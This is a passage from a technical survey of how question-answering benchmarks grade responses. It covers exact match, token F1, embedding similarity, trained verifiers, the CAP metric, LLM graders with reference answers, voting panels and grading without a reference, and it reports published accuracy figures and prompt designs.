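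How the text is normalised also changes the score. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) removes articles and punctuation for exact match, but describes its token F1 as using text that is only lowercased and split at spaces. Leaving in "the" lowers the correct sentence's score from 0.5 to 0.44. Token F1 scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both normalised the text the same way.

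*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) examines how often these methods go wrong. Human raters judged 17,655 responses to SQuAD questions that did not exactly match the reference answer, and considered 55 percent of them equivalent to it. In extreme cases, "0.5–1.4 m" scores zero against "50–140 cm", though the lengths are the same, and "P is not equal to NP" scores above 0.8 against the different claim "NP is not equal to co-NP".

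Token F1 is also symmetric, so swapping the response and the reference doesn't change the score, even though it can change whether the response is correct. The response "rain" scores 0.67 against the reference "infrequent rain" and leaves out something important. The response "infrequent rain" also scores 0.67 against the reference "rain", but it adds a detail instead.

Some researchers value token F1 for its partial credit. *MemRR* (2026), a benchmark for systems with long-term memory, reports it beside an LLM grader's score for this reason. But Bulian and colleagues found that the share of answers equivalent to the reference was similar across all scores above zero, so a response that scores 0.6 is not twice as correct as one that scores 0.3. The score also depends on the number of references. Token F1 for three systems rose by about 7.5 points when their answers were compared with all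 available references (three per question on average) instead of one.

### Containment and token recall

Checking whether an answer contains the reference allows for correct answers written as full sentences, but it also accepts answers that deny the reference or include it in a list of guesses. If the program compares characters instead of whole words, it can also match by accident, as when the reference "no" appears inside "unknown".

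Scores published as exact match sometimes count containment too. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports "normalized string exact match" on TriviaQA and three other question sets, but it also counts a response as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. By that definition, the sentence about Nolan would score 1 instead of 0.

Token recall, a more lenient version, measures the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) compared it with other methods on 171,228 answers about fictional facts. Exact match and an LLM grader disagreed on 32 percent of the answers, and each time the LLM grader accepted an answer that exact match rejected.

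Answer length caused a second problem. As the systems received more text to read, their answers became longer, and exact match and token F1 fell. But when the extra text was varied, token recall and the LLM grader's score rose. A researcher who looked only at token F1 would have concluded that the extra text made the answers worse. The close agreement between token recall and the LLM grader deserves less weight, however, because the grader was instructed to accept answers that contained the reference.

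### Embedding similarity and the choice of cutoff

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The grader computes the cosine of the angle between the response's vector and the reference's, and accepts the response if the cosine is above a cutoff. BERTScore, a widely used variant, compares the texts word by word and combines the results.

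These methods can recognise synonyms that share no letters, but they also give similar vectors to words with different meanings if those words appear in similar sentences. Li and colleagues found that BERTScore and a related trained model often treated "apple" and "pear", "king" and "queen", or "left" and "right" as equivalent, especially when the answers were short.

Any method that produces a score needs a cutoff to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and the choice of cutoff can greatly affect how often the method agrees with human graders. In *CFMatch*, Li and colleagues labelled 1,688 answers to reading-comprehension questions by hand and compared the labels with token F1. The two disagreed on 303 answers with a cutoff of 0.3, 51 with a cutoff of 0.5 and 100 with a cutoff of 0.7.

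The best cutoff depends on the length of the responses. If a response of *n* words contains a two-word reference, its token F1 is 4/(*n* + 2), which is 0.5 for six words and 0.18 for twenty. A cutoff of 0.5 would reject every correct response longer than six words, while a cutoff low enough to accept them would also accept a response that names the wrong Nolan.

Ilia and Aziz found a similar effect with ROUGE-L, which scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. On 100 responses to TriviaQA questions, ROUGE-L with a cutoff of 0.1 was among the three best automated graders, alongside two LLMs. With a cutoff of 0.3 it was mediocre, and at least one paper they surveyed used 0.7. A cutoff from another study is therefore unreliable unless that study's responses were of similar length.

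### Models trained to recognise equivalent answers

Another approach is to train a model to judge which differences between a response and the reference matter. Bulian and colleagues built BEM (BERT matching) by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from Google, on 9,090 of their human-labelled SQuAD examples. Raters marked a response equivalent if it conveyed at least the same information as the reference, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. BEM takes the question, the reference and the response as input and returns the probability that the response is equivalent, with a default cutoff of 0.5.

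On new SQuAD examples, again without exact matches, BEM agreed with people 89.7 percent of the time. Token F1 reached 76 percent with a cutoff of 0.5 and 82.9 percent with a tuned one, and BERTScore reached 70.9 percent even after tuning. Exact match scored 54.7 percent, the same as rejecting every answer. Including the question helped BEM slightly, because "secondary school" is a complete answer only if the question mentions teachers. Including the source passage as well made BEM slightly worse.

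BEM did much worse on unfamiliar material. On the 1,688 answers in *CFMatch*, it disagreed with people 702 times, whereas exact match wrongly rejected only 102 answers. Many of the questions asked for a choice between two options, and BEM accepted "less" for "more" and "Thursday" for "Wednesday". Developers should test a trained model on a new kind of question before relying on it.

Li and colleagues designed PEDANTS to be smaller and easier to inspect. It works in two steps, both using logistic regression, a simple statistical method that adds up weighted features to get a probability. The first step predicts the type of question, such as "who" or "when", and which of the seven quiz rules applies. The second combines these predictions with token F1, precision, recall and the words themselves to judge whether the answer is correct. They trained it on BEM's examples and new ones that GPT-4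 generated from a few handwritten samples.

PEDANTS uses the question type to treat answers with equal scores differently. "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" and "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021" both have a token F1 of 0.5, but the first is an alias and the second lacks the required day and month. But PEDANTS encodes little world knowledge, so it can do little more than count shared words when an answer uses a word that was not in its training data, such as "chilly" for "cold".

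### Context-Aware Precision

A 2026 proposal by Yotkova and colleagues compares statements instead of bare answers. A small language model first combines the question with the reference to make one statement, and the question with the response to make another. A second model then estimates the probability that one statement implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. It does this in both directions, because a response can follow from the reference without containing all of it. The score for one direction is:

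D(A → B) = P(A implies B) + 0.3 × P(neither)

Context-Aware Precision, or CAP, is a weighted average of the two directions:

CAP = 0.85 × D(reference → response) + 0.15 × D(response → reference)

The table shows what the formula would give for several of the eight classes of answer if the second model were always certain and right. The question in every row except the fourth asks for the names of Barack Obama's children.

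| Class | Example | Reference implies response? | Response implies reference? | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | "Sasha and Malia" | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| Partial | "Malia" | Yes | Neither | 0.90 |
| Correct with accurate additions | The names with the right birth years | Neither | Yes | 0.41 |
| Alternative correct | "Jicheng" for Peking | Neither | Neither | 0.30 |
| Contradictory | "He has no children" | Contradicts | Contradicts | 0.00 |

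Even with perfect components, CAP would give half an answer a much higher score than a full answer with accurate extra detail. The full answer would still score 0.41 if its birth years were wrong, because the reference doesn't mention them.

Yotkova and colleagues tested CAP on 7,827 answers that a language model had written to fit the eight classes. People relabelled a sample from the same collection and largely agreed with the intended classes. For pairs of answers from different ranks, CAP gave the better answer a higher score 77.7 percent of the time, compared with 56.2 percent for BERTScore and 61.1 percent for COMET, a measure designed for machine translation. Chance would give 50 percent. But when one answer was partial and the other was correct with accurate additions, CAP gave the correct one a higher score only 16.3 percent of the time, as expected from its formula.

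Alternative correct answers are a more serious problem because they are common. When GPT-4o answered about 1,000 of the questions, people classified nearly a quarter of its responses as alternative correct answers. These responses had an average CAP score of 0.32, barely above the 0.26 for invalid answers. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, alternative correct answers scored lower on average than invalid ones (0.27 versus 0.39).

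CAP therefore ranks answers better than the older measures do, but a cutoff on its score would not give reliable verdicts. Yotkova and colleagues did not compare it with BEM, PEDANTS or an LLM grader, so it is unclear whether CAP improves on any of them.

### How human grading changed the ranking in 2023

Kamalloo and colleagues tested 12 systems, including InstructGPT without worked examples, on 301 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. Two of the researchers judged all 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which system had produced each one, and they could use a search engine. They disagreed on 13.6 percent of the answers, and a third person settled those. The table shows five of the systems. The last three were trained for question answering and gave short answers.

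| System | Exact match | Token F1 | BEM | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no worked examples | 12.6% | 27.5% | 63.5% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 worked examples | 33.9% | 50.5% | 59.5% | 75.8% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 52.3% | 52.5% | 58.8% |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 61.2% | 65.8% | 73.1% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 73.1% |

Human grading raised the scores by 24 points on average, but the gain varied widely between systems. EMDR² ranked first by exact match, while InstructGPT with worked examples rose from second to last by exact match to first by human judgment. It led EMDR² by only about eight questions, so the order at the top is uncertain, but its rise from near the bottom is clear. The rankings by exact match, token F1 and BEM had correlations of 0.23, 0.37 and 0.70 with the human ranking, where 1 means that two rankings are identical and 0 that they are unrelated.

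Exact match had rejected 493 answers that people accepted. Half of these meant the same as the reference answer, and another 15 percent were either more specific or less specific than it, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". About a fifth answered questions with many possible answers, and 14 percent involved ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers. BEM still rejected 217 of the 493. It also accepted 18 long InstructGPT answers that contained unsupported claims and that people had marked wrong, which helps explain why it ranked the two versions of InstructGPT in the wrong order.

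Answer patterns, the method from the early TREC evaluations, did better. On 444 TREC questions, they ranked seven systems in the same order as people did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. But the scores were about 10 points too low, and someone has to write a pattern for every question.

### What later tests found

The problem persists with newer models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models on 15 tasks and told them to end each response with "Final answer:" and the answer. A program then extracted that part and compared it with the reference, using ROUGE-L for the reading tasks. They checked the program's grades against those of a large LLM grader, which agreed with people on 97.5 percent of a sample of 3,212.

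On the reading tasks, which included HotpotQA, text comparison understated the accuracy of 13 models from three well-known families by 12 to 31 points. Small models often didn't follow the format, so the program found nothing to extract. Larger ones followed it but wrote too much after "Final answer:". The errors also changed the rankings of the 36 models. Qwen-3 4B rose by seven places on average, and the larger Qwen-3 8B fell by seven.

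Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues then trained a successor to BEM on about a million examples that the LLM grader had labelled. On HotpotQA, the new model was right 90.8 percent of the time, compared with 75.6 percent for text comparison and 89.6 percent for an LLM grader more than 50 times its size. The comparison somewhat favours the new model because the same LLM labelled both its training data and the test. Using the new model only when extraction failed gained just two points on the reading tasks, since most errors came from comparing answers rather than extracting them.

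Text comparison distorts rankings less when the systems write in a similar style. *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared several methods of supplying documents to one language model. Exact match, token F1 and an LLM grader all ranked the methods in the same order, and the LLM grader's scores were about 9 points higher than exact match for every method. Exact match is therefore safer for comparing versions of one system than models from different developers, as long as the change being tested does not affect answer length.

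### When text comparison is still the right choice

Text comparison works well when the question allows only one form of answer, such as a year, a product code or a choice from a fixed list. Forcing other answers into a fixed format can change what the test measures. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told models to reply with only the final answer, average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 43.1 percent, compared with 73.6 percent when the models could reason first. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 66 percent with the strict format to 82.4 percent with no required format.

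Cost is another reason. Li and colleagues measured what it took in 2024 to grade 10,000 answers:

| Grader | Time | Storage | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match or token F1 | 3 seconds | None | None |
| PEDANTS | 1 minute | 5 MB | None |
| BERTScore | 5 minutes | 499 MB | None |
| GPT-4 | 2 hours 20 minutes | Not known | $120 |
| Prometheus 2, an open LLM grader | 19 hours | 12 GB | None |

The difference grows when developers grade repeatedly during training. Using GPT-4 to grade 10,000 answers per round, for three models trained for three rounds each, would have taken 21 hours and cost more than $1,000. Cheaper graders now exist, such as the successor to BEM, which takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop, or a little over half an hour for 10,000.

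Text comparison also gives exactly repeatable results. Anyone with the same responses, references and code can reproduce the score years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw an LLM that it offers as an online service.

Exact match is also useful as a first stage, because it rarely accepts a wrong answer if the references are sound. A developer can accept the exact matches and send only the remaining responses to a more expensive grader. This can also prevent some of that grader's errors. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, GPT-4 rejected "Jermaine Jackson" as the singer of a song with Michael Jackson, although the reference answer was the same name.

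## Grading with a language model and a reference answer

An LLM grader with a reference answer does not need to know the answer itself. Badshah and Sajjad (2024) found in *Reference-Guided Verdict* that models that had answered a question wrongly could still grade responses to it accurately once they had the reference. Whoever builds the grader must choose the contents of the prompt, the form of the verdict, and which model or models to use.

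### Inside one grading call

Haas and colleagues published the full prompt for SimpleQA Verified. It is 1,124 words long, and only the question, the reference answer and the response change between calls. The table lists the prompt's parts in order.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Compare a question, a "gold target" (the reference) and a predicted answer, and choose one of three grades |
| Correct answers | Four example responses, then the reasons why they are correct |
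| Incorrect answers | Six example responses, then the reasons |
| Answers that count as not attempted | Seven example responses, then the reasons |
| Special cases | Notes on numeric ranges, details that the question implies or doesn't require, and misspelled names |
| The case to grade | The question, the reference and the response |
| Output format | A for correct, B for incorrect or C for not attempted, with no other text |

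All 17 example responses answer the same question, about the names of Barack Obama's children, so they show how a small change in wording changes the verdict. But they cover only one type of answer, a short list of names. The notes add examples with numbers, places and titles, but none where the answer is a date, the most common type of answer in the original SimpleQA. Anyone adapting the prompt should add examples of the types of answer their own questions require.

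To grade the response "It was the striker Weghorst", a program copies the question, the reference answer and the response into the prompt and sends it to the grader. Haas and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the grader. If the grader returns "A", the program records the response as correct. After the last response is graded, the program counts how many responses received each letter. Placing the fixed instructions first in the prompt can save money, because many providers charge less for opening text they have recently processed.

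In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tell the grader in capital letters that the reference is always correct and the question valid. They also tell it to compare only the final answer and ignore any mistakes in the reasoning. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026), a study of coordinating AI agents, reprints their prompt.

Without an instruction to trust the reference, a grader may overrule it. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) gives the example of a question about which German foreign minister signed the Treaty of Versailles. The reference and the response both named Hermann Müller. The grader, the small model Mistral 7B, marked the response wrong, with the explanation that Müller had been chancellor and that Gustav Stresemann had signed the treaty. Müller held both offices at different times, and Stresemann did not sign. The instruction helps prevent such errors, but a grader that follows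 it will also accept any error in the reference, such as "Charles Byrne" given as the name of a football club.

A grader that sees the responding model's reasoning may also accept a wrong answer because the argument for it is persuasive. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, a 2026 study of systems that can decline to answer, therefore withholds that reasoning from the grader.

### Reading the verdict

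The SimpleQA Verified prompt keeps a small inconsistency from the original. One line specifies the words CORRECT, INCORRECT or NOT ATTEMPTED as the output, and the last line specifies a letter. If the grader replied with a word and the program took the first capital A, B or C in the output, it would record both "CORRECT" and "INCORRECT" as not attempted, because the first such letter in each is C. It would record "NOT ATTEMPTED" as correct, because the first such letter is A.

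A safer program removes surrounding spaces and accepts the output only if exactly one of the three letters remains. Otherwise, it can call the grader again, and pass the response to a person if the second attempt also fails. Counting unreadable output as incorrect creates strict errors. For example, if a system answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and the grader's output is unreadable for 18 of the correct answers, the system's score falls from 60 to 58.2 percent. Leaving unreadable cases out of the total can also distort the score, because long or unusual responses may cause most of them. Published results should include the number of unreadable cases.

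Some graders produce unreadable output on a whole test. Liu and colleagues tried two graders trained by other teams, xVerify and a model from Tencent, with the prompt from a benchmark called VerifyBench. Neither followed the unfamiliar instructions, so Liu and colleagues could not report their accuracy. Software can prevent unreadable output by letting the model choose only among the permitted letters. But a grader that receives an empty response or a damaged prompt must then still choose a letter, and nobody will notice the fault.

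### Two verdicts, three verdicts or a score

Two verdicts are enough for plain accuracy, but they group refusals with false answers. SimpleQA's three verdicts separate them, which a developer needs to calculate the F-score or penalise wrong answers. Liu and colleagues instead use a third verdict, "invalid", for text that breaks off or repeats itself endlessly, refusals, and questions with a faulty reference. General models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were much worse at recognising invalid responses than at separating correct from incorrect ones, and they often missed repetition and truncation. An ordinary program can find many of these cases before grading, and Liu and colleagues used one to detect repeated text.

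A five-point scale, or a score from 0 to 1, can give partial credit, but like token F1 it needs a cutoff to decide which answers count as correct. If a grader gives 50 of 100 responses five points, 15 four points and 10 three points, the system's accuracy is 50, 65 or 75 percent, depending on whether the cutoff is five, four or three. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) considers such cutoffs unreliable because scoring models are not trained to make yes-or-no decisions. In its tests, the 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2, a model designed to give scores, was right 75.1 percent of the time, compared with 96.4 percent for GPT-4o. The two models also differ in size and ability, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the scoring scale.

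A score between 0 and 1 is easy to mistake for a probability. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) computes an adjusted score from CompassVerifier's output on competition mathematics and warns that it is not a calibrated probability, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80 percent of such responses are correct. These scores may still help in choosing which responses a person should check. For questions with one factual answer, separate verdicts with written definitions are easier to apply and audit than numerical scores.

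### Reasoning, batches and repeated runs

A grader can reason in writing before it gives a verdict. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o with and without this step. On 6,122 responses, reasoning raised accuracy from 96.4 to 97.0 percent and increased the cost by 54 percent, from $13.09 to $20.15. On another 6,468 responses, from sets of questions unlike those in the first test, it lowered accuracy from 96.2 to 95.9 percent. Reasoning therefore did not reliably improve accuracy. GPT-4o dates from 2024, however, and many newer models reason before answering even when not prompted to, so the choice is now often how much reasoning to pay for.

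An explanation that follows the verdict cannot improve it, because the model has already written the verdict. In their 2024 study, Badshah and Sajjad first asked for True or False with a brief explanation, and then for just the one word. A panel of three graders agreed with people equally well both ways. Explanations still help show why a grader errs, as in the Müller case, but the grader can invent them. In another case from *DAFE*, the question was when the New England Patriots last played the Miami Dolphins, and the reference was 24 November 2024. A grader accepted 1 January 2023 and explained that this date matched the information provided.

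Grading several responses in one call means sending the instructions only once. If each case takes 60 words, grading ten responses separately with the SimpleQA Verified prompt means sending about 11,800 words, compared with 1,700 for one batch. Discounts for repeated opening text reduce the saving. However, if the grader skips a response in a batch, every later verdict may be matched to the wrong response, unless each has a number that the grader must repeat. One response may also affect the verdict on the next. The published prompts described here all take one response per call. A developer who prefers batches should first grade a few hundred responses both ways and compare the verdicts.

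Whether repeated runs help depends on the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next word. Badshah and Sajjad ran three graders five times at this setting in 2024 and found that the verdicts were stable, although the explanations varied. Repeating the call at zero therefore uses more compute but adds little information. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* describes its grader as almost deterministic on fixed hardware and software. At higher temperatures the verdicts vary more, which is useful for finding weak points in the prompt.

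### General models and trained verifiers

A general model can apply any rules the prompt describes. A trained verifier is a model, usually smaller, that developers have trained further on labelled grading cases. Chen and colleagues built one, xVerify, using the responses of 19 models to 24 sets of questions, which covered multiple choice, mathematics, short answers and classification. GPT-4o labelled each selected response twice, and people also labelled every response in the two test sets. The harder test set used seven sets of questions that were not in the training data, and some of its responses came from four models that were not in the training data either.

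Liu and colleagues made a harder test, VerifierBench. They began with more than 1.3 million responses and had three sizes of Qwen2.5 grade them. They discarded the responses on which all three agreed as too easy. DeepSeek-V3 then graded the rest with several prompts. Responses on which its verdicts agreed went into the training data for CompassVerifier. People labelled the others, and most of those went into the test.

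*AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) combines a general model, GPT-5.4-Mini, with short programs that settle recurring kinds of comparison. Zhao and colleagues tested it on VerifierBench and three other benchmarks, two for general verification and one for science. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels. For xVerify and CompassVerifier, the last column uses published results that they collected.

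| Grader | Type | xVerify's harder test | VerifierBench | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 96.2 | 76.4 | |
| GPT-4.1 | General | | 81.1 | |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, standard prompts | General | | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | Trained | 95.5 | 79.8 | |
| xVerify, 8 billion | Trained | | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| CompassVerifier, 3 billion | Trained | | 85.0 | |
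| CompassVerifier, 32 billion | Trained | | 90.8 | 89.4 |
| AutoVerifier | General, with programs | | 93.1 | 93.1 |

GPT-4o scored 20 points lower on VerifierBench than on xVerify's test, mostly because Liu and colleagues had removed the easy cases from VerifierBench. Neither score predicts how accurately GPT-4o would grade answers to a new set of factual questions. The selection also lowered the scores of the Qwen2.5 models, because a case could enter VerifierBench only if they disagreed on it. This explains part of the gap between the 7-billion-parameter CompassVerifier, which was right 87.5 percent of the time, and Qwen2.5 of the same size, which was right 57.9 percent of the time.

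Training made very small models useful as graders. The smallest xVerify model scored within a point of GPT-4o on the harder xVerify test and above it on VerifierBench. But general models have since improved. GPT-5.4-Mini with a standard prompt matched the largest CompassVerifier on VerifierBench, whereas GPT-4.1 had trailed it by almost ten points. Other trained verifiers remain competitive. On three of the four benchmarks, CoSineVerifier, a 4-billion-parameter model that can run calculations, averaged 92.7 percent, and AutoVerifier averaged 93.0 percent.

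Much of this testing uses mathematics and science questions, where a grader must recognise equivalent formulas. On the knowledge questions in VerifierBench, which were also selected to be hard, GPT-4.1 was right 84.0 percent of the time, the smallest xVerify model 87.1 percent and the largest CompassVerifier model 95.1 percent.

A trained verifier is a sensible choice for grading large numbers of responses, for instance during training, and a developer can keep an exact copy of it. But its training fixes some of its grading rules. CompassVerifier was less affected by a change of prompt than xVerify, though the accuracy of its largest version still fell from 89.7 to 86.8 percent on the hard part of VerifyBench. A general model is a better fit for a benchmark with unusual rules, such as Ko and colleagues' rule on invented excuses.

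### Panels and what voting can remove

A panel combines the verdicts of several graders, usually by majority vote. In a 2024 study, Badshah and Sajjad used Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B to grade answers from each of the same three models on three sets of 100 questions, which gave nine comparisons with human labels. The panel agreed with the human labels more than its best member did in five comparisons, equally in two and less in two. It agreed more than its worst member did in all nine. The samples were small, but the results suggest that a panel mainly protects against choosing a poor grader.

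Voting works well when graders make different mistakes. If three graders are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8 percent of responses. Shared errors limit the gain. The second row of the table assumes that all graders misjudge the same 5 percent of responses and that their other errors are independent.

| Errors | One grader | Three graders | Five graders |
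|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| Half shared by every grader | 90% | 94.2% | 94.9% |

If all the graders on a panel are wrong about the same 5 percent of answers, adding more graders cannot raise accuracy above 95 percent. Graders share errors when they receive the same faulty reference or ambiguous rule, or have the same gaps in knowledge. Several runs of one model share even more errors, so voting over them removes only the random variation between runs. Weak graders can also outvote a strong one. A majority vote among one grader that is right 95 percent of the time and two that are right 75 percent of the time is right about 92 percent of the time, even if their errors are independent.

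A vote also cannot settle what the grading rules should be. When the question was what Neil Armstrong said on the Moon, people accepted "one small step for man", but the LLM graders rejected it because the reference answer had "a man". Badshah and Sajjad consider the LLM graders right, but that depends on whether the benchmark requires the exact words.

### Calling a third grader only when two disagree

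*DAFE*, which Badshah and Sajjad later renamed CLEV, is a cheaper form of the three-member panel. Two graders judge every response, and a third decides only if they disagree. With two possible verdicts, the result is always the same as a full majority vote by the same three graders, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree.

The number of calls saved depends on how often the first two graders disagree. Badshah and Sajjad used Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B as the first two, with GPT-3.5 as the third. Disagreement reached 20.3 percent on TriviaQA and 44.3 percent on FreshQA, a set of questions that includes recent events. At these rates, grading 1,000 responses would take 2,203 or 2,443 calls instead of 3,000. This saves the most money when the third grader is the expensive one, since it would grade only 203 or 443 of the responses.

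On FreshQA, the combined verdicts matched human judgments more closely than any single grader's did, but less closely than on HotpotQA. The graders tended to accept outdated answers, as in the Patriots case. When the first two graders make the same mistake, the third is not used. If all three voted, a dissenting third grader would still be outvoted, but the disagreement would be recorded as a sign that the response needed checking.

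With three possible verdicts, the equivalence with majority voting still holds, but the three graders may all disagree, with one choosing "correct", another "incorrect" and the third "not attempted". The developer then needs a rule for ties, such as sending the response to a person.

### Graders in use in 2026

Recent studies use graders ranging from a single small model to a panel of large ones. *SciEGQA* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of questions about scientific papers that now includes results for models from 2026. It uses a panel of five graders: DeepSeek-V4, Gemini 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Qwen3-235B-A22B. Each receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and returns only "correct" or "incorrect". A response counts as correct if at least three graders accept it.

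The panel agreed with people on 184 of 200 responses, or 92 percent. Five independent graders, each right 90 percent of the time, would together have been wrong on only about two. The graders probably made some of the same errors, which would explain part of the difference, but Yu and colleagues do not report each grader's accuracy, and some of the 16 disagreements may be human mistakes. Three of the five graders (GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Qwen3) come from families that include models under test. Each has only a fifth of the vote, which limits any favouritism towards its own family.

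*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* uses a much older model, Llama 3.1 8B, to grade answers to TriviaQA and SimpleQA questions as "YES" or "NO". The paper also uses two models from other families to regrade some of the responses, to check for errors specific to Llama. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* uses the 3-billion-parameter CompassVerifier only as a diagnostic alongside a rule-based grader.

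Some of these descriptions identify the grader more precisely than others. Haas and colleagues name the version of GPT-4.1 released on 14 April 2025, and anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B. But "Claude 4.6" could refer to more than one model, so another team could not be sure of reproducing that vote.

### Finding weak points by grading repeatedly

Wei and colleagues read 300 of the original SimpleQA grader's verdicts, 100 of each kind, and disagreed with only two. At that rate, someone would have to read thousands of verdicts to find enough errors to learn from. Haas and colleagues found difficult cases faster by looking for responses on which the grader disagreed with itself:

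1. Collect responses to the benchmark's questions from several models.
2. Grade each response ten times with the current prompt at a temperature of 2.0, which makes the verdicts vary much more than usual.
3. Sort the responses by how much their ten verdicts differ. A response with five verdicts of correct and five of incorrect comes near the top, and one with ten identical verdicts goes to the bottom.
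4. Read the responses at the top and look for patterns.
5. Change the rules, the examples or the references to settle each pattern.

They found four patterns. The table shows an example of each and the change that addresses it.

| Pattern | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer with extra information or a correction to the question | The right governor of Assam, with a later end to his term | Grade only the part that answers the question |
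| A number that is nearly right | 180 stars per hour, when the reference for astronomer Annie Jump Cannon's rate is 200 | Write the accepted range into the reference |
| A claim that the information is missing or hard to find | No footballer called Juan Guzmán in the major databases | Add examples of such responses as "not attempted" |
| A vague answer or an objection to the question | A character in the series *Severance* worked in his department for "a very long time", when the reference is seven years | Add examples of such responses as "not attempted" |

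The changes made the prompt 161 words longer. Haas and colleagues show several verdicts that the new prompt changed, but they do not report how much it improved agreement with people. A developer could measure this by comparing the old and new prompts on responses not used in the revision. A prompt that works for one set of questions may also fail on another. For example, Liu and colleagues needed a separate prompt in Chinese to get reliable verdicts on the Chinese version of SimpleQA.

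When a model does not let users change the temperature, disagreement between two different graders can serve the same purpose, although it also reflects differences between the models. Neither method finds errors that a grader makes consistently. If a grader accepts the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, the response goes to the bottom of the list and nobody reads it.

Finding consistent errors requires labelled responses. Zhao and colleagues compared their grader's verdicts with the labels on 5,000 examples and grouped the errors by type. For each recurring error, they wrote a rule with cases where it should and should not apply. An answer of 1 + 3.14 may be acceptable for 1 + π in an applied problem that expects a rounded value, but not in one that asks for an exact result. If a rule was precise enough, they turned it into a program that could accept a response, reject it or leave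 it to the language model. They kept a program only if it introduced no new errors on the 5,000 examples. They put rules that needed judgment into the prompt.

On the four benchmarks, the revised prompt alone raised average accuracy from 91.0 to 91.3 percent, and adding the programs raised it to 93.1 percent. The programs also reduced calls to the language model by 32 percent. Similar programs could handle dates, units and numeric ranges in factual questions, leaving the language model to judge names and descriptions.

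## Grading when the reference is missing or incomplete

Many questions people ask AI systems have no reference answer, and existing references can be out of date or leave out correct answers. The grader must then rely on its own knowledge or on evidence found for it.

### Grading from the question and the response alone

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether language models can judge correctness without a reference. Finance professionals wrote 160 difficult questions with worked reference answers. One asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts for 2023. Six language models gave 1,200 responses to these questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Experts labelled each response three times, and Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14 percent without a clear consensus.

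Five of the models then graded the responses with no reference, with a reference the grader had written itself, and with one written by a person. The table shows their agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table separates questions the grader had answered correctly from those it got wrong.

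| Grader | Right: no reference | Right: own | Right: human | Wrong: no reference | Wrong: own | Wrong: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

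Without a reference, no grader's kappa exceeded 0.18 on questions it could not answer. Having the grader write its own reference first did not reliably help, because it then compared the response with its own mistake. Kappa depends on how many of the responses are correct, so the two halves of the table are not strictly comparable. But a human-written reference raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.16 to 0.81 on the questions it got wrong, and this comparison uses the same responses.

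The reference mattered more than the choice of model. Across all questions, the small Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 as a grader with human-written references, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 with its own references and 0.47 with none. Yet GPT-4o was much better at answering the 160 finance questions, getting 68 percent right compared with Qwen's 46 percent.

A model can write the reference, as long as it is correct. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the graders' agreement was 0.69 when they were given human-written references and 0.61 when they were given GPT-4o's answers, which experts had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. Verifying a model's answer could save much of the hour or so that it took to prepare each finance question and its reference. Verification is essential, though, because models can write faulty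 references. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions and found a wrong answer or faulty reasoning in 15, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

The experts also saw the human-written reference and were told to grade as if it were correct. Their labels therefore partly measure agreement with that reference, which favours the graders that received it.

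### Too generous or too strict

In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested graders in three languages and found that they tended to accept incorrect answers when they had no reference. In the most extreme case, adding the reference changed 85 percent of the verdicts. On a subset with human labels, the changes generally brought the graders' verdicts closer to people's.

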